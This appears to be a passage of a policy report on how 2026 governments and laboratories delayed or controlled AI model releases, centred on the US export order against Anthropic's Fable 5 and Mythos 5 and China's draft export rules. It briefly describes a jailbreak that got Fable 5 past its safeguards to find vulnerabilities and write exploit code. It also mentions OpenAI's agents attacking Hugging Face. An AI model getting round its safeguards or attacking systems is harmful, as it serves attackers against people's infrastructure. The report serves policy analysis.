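In the report on GPT-2's final release, Solaiman and colleagues recommended that AI organisations agree on ways to weigh a release's benefits against its risks and help outsiders analyse those risks. They also recommended private channels between laboratories, with a named contact at each, where researchers could discuss unpublished work and coordinate when to publish it.

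A private channel would have helped both OpenAI and the groups trying to replicate GPT-2. OpenAI could not learn the status of most of these efforts, and the Brown students had failed to reach the model's developers. But a laboratory that uses such a channel has to tell competitors how far it has got, which companies especially want to keep secret.

The Partnership on AI, which had helped develop Salesforce's review process for CTRL, published six recommendations on responsible publication in 2021. It wanted researchers to discuss harmful consequences openly, laboratory leaders to review them earlier in a project, and conferences to consider them in peer review. These recommendations mostly concern papers, so a laboratory could follow all of them and still publish a model's weights on the day training finished. In 2023 the Partnership addressed release more directly, advising developers of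 the most advanced models to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access, but developers face no penalty for ignoring this advice.

In 2021, researchers proposed a neutral staged release board, mainly to protect auditors. Such a board might also have decided who should get Mythos, and done so more fairly than Anthropic could. But it would have no power over a developer that didn't submit its models, so it could improve how people use a delay but not lengthen it.

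The American government's voluntary scheme of 2026 comes closer to an agreement on timing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, which told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using the framework to require a licence or approval. Four weeks later, Anthropic promised government testers early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, but it did not specify a minimum period.

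Developers can adopt a common practice without any agreement between them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Zhipu warned organisations about flaws in their systems before ending its two-week delay of GLM-5.3. Nobody in 2019 could have counted on a developer to do this, but Zhipu alone decided how long to wait.

### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

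The American government went beyond voluntary measures ten days after the executive order. It used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals; Anthropic shuts both models down for everyone |
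| 14 June | Critics of the order publish an open letter |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered the company to suspend access to the model for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so to comply it had to cut off Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

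The government was worried about a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the jailbreak gave users something that worked like a cyber weapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

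Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to find several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration code.

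On the facts Anthropic gives, this argument about marginal risk is strong, because anyone who wanted that demonstration could have got it from a Chinese model that the order didn't cover. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of business at stake. Its tests also cover only what Amazon's researchers extracted, while officials may have feared that the same gap in the safeguards would let someone reach more dangerous abilities. The department's letter never explained the danger, so it didn't settle the question.

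The two sides settled the dispute with a technical fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the flaw was hardly serious enough to justify a worldwide shutdown. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the outcome as official approval. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

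Customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days, and the partners in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. About 100 American organisations got it back on 26 June, while foreign partners waited longer. Partners could presumably still use Mythos Preview, which the order didn't mention. Even so, the order was meant to keep a hacking tool from attackers, and it took that tool from defenders Anthropic had vetted.

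The White House also used a gentler method that month. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI replied that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order was the first use of American export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein. Its legal basis was doubtful because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who asks the model a question never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The department has previously said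 that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by distilling its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously do this, yet the rules on release to foreigners explicitly exclude object code. Rozenshtein considers another theory, that the controlled item is a dangerous answer, such as instructions for a cyberattack. That might justify blocking particular answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign use of American technology over the internet,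 which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. It lifted the order a week after the lawsuit.

### Models from abroad and weights already published

An order like the one against Fable 5 would achieve very little against published weights because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall them. Tech Policy Press notes that American export licensing has so far not covered open-weight models for this reason. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

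Governments can limit the supply of chips, which takes effect before there are any weights to publish. They can also regulate hosting, because few amateurs can run a model as large as GLM-5.3 themselves. The United States could require American hosts to watch for attacks. But if it forbade them to offer Chinese models at all, users would probably move to foreign hosts that it can't supervise.

American officials have also threatened to punish the developers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were on the table. Such a threat might deter a company that wants American customers, but its stated purpose was to stop distillation, so a Chinese company could comply fully and still publish weights.

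Uren argues against banning foreign open-weight models, using the attack on Hugging Face as his example. The company first tried to analyse the break-in with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own hardware, then helped the company go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A ban would have taken this tool from a law-abiding American company, while a criminal could have ignored the ban.

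### China's draft controls

Only the Chinese government can order Zhipu, Moonshot or DeepSeek to keep their weights private, and in October 2026 it proposed a way to do so. On 16 October its ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that passes any of three thresholds:

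- Training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some public measure, such as performance, safety or number of requests.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", a category related to national security and public safety. If this condition applies to every model, the rule covers fewer models than the thresholds alone would.

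The numerical thresholds would not have covered Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the most important model here. No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by late October, and the largest were at about a fifth of it. Kimi K3 exceeds 2 trillion parameters, but none of Zhipu's models do, so GLM-5.3 would have needed a licence only if officials had ranked it among the top ten. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a separate part of the draft would ban exports of certain AI technology for writing malicious code and require licences for some AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities.

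The American order cut off foreigners' access to a hosted model whose weights stayed in the United States. China's proposal is almost the reverse. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that China would let foreigners keep using its models through websites and APIs but control the transfer of the technology itself. China's approach is better suited to making a delay last, because nobody can undo the publication of weights.

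The proposed export rule may still delay releases very little. The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse against critical infrastructure, but it also promises simpler procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licences. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would remain available. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule is final. Until then, companies only have to register exports in advance, and a state-affiliated account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly.

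Webster wrote in August that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). China's draft expansion of export controls on AI does not settle that question. In early December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the draft as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls* (2026).

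Chinese companies have still become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models. The companies may have been anticipating the rule, but they also had other reasons, since the security firm CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If the change lasts, it could do more to prolong the protected period than any promise by an American company, because these companies have been the ones ending it.

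### Proposals in the United States and the law in Europe

In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would require AI companies to meet a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

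The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model for dangers such as serious cyberattacks, and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

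At the faster rate of repair in the earlier example, defenders would fix about 20% of the flaws in 30 days and 37% in 60 days, but only if the agency shared the model or its findings with them. The review would work best for a model well ahead of all others. If the model only matched a Chinese model already online, the review would mostly delay the American company.

Other proposals would restrict who may use Chinese models. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, and a House report in November urged a ban in federal systems and the riskiest critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). These measures might protect the government from hidden faults in the models, but they wouldn't stop an attacker from getting the models. Another bill would instead promote American open-weight models, according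 to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

None of these bills was close to becoming law at the start of December, and any that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democratic Representative Lori Trahan was already reworking another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting of safety incidents.

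The European Union's AI Act sets no waiting period. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of China's proposed threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from this duty. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but once the weights are published, this power has the same limit as an American order.

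### Competition, political power and research

Competition law makes it risky for developers to agree on release dates. Authorities usually treat rivals who jointly hold back a product as a cartel, and a company selling an expensive model would benefit from keeping a free one off the market. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the leading American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal exemption that would let them cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The paper proposes that companies using the exemption should in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

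This would answer part of the objection, because the public would get something back and defenders would know roughly when to expect the weights. In 2019, Hugh Zhang asked OpenAI for a release date for similar reasons. A narrower exemption might be safer. It would let companies tell one another about dangerous abilities and attempted thefts without discussing when they will sell anything, and would leave any compulsory delay to a government that doesn't profit from it.

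Governments have their own reasons to abuse such a power. The June order came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist the company, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other companies' models with comparable abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but outsiders cannot rule that out because the letter did not explain the order.

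Few of the order's critics conclude that governments should have no such power. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from one of the groups that helped draft the open letter, accepts that states may regulate their companies but asks for a more transparent process. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. A law could require published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal. The Gottheimer bill's deadline is a useful start because it would prevent an agency from blocking a model by doing nothing.

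Limits on weights would hurt researchers most, because they can't study how a model changes under fine-tuning, or examine its internals, through an ordinary API. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access but do little about domestic misuse. Another Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would only send the rest of the world to Chinese models. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

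These arguments are strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a review that ends after 30 or 60 days. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but rejects the conclusion that open models should be exempt from the duty to reduce risks. Researchers could also study a model during the review if a neutral board gave them the weights under contract. The weights could then leak, as LLaMA's did within a week of its restricted release, so the board would have to keep the group small or let researchers work on the board's own computers.
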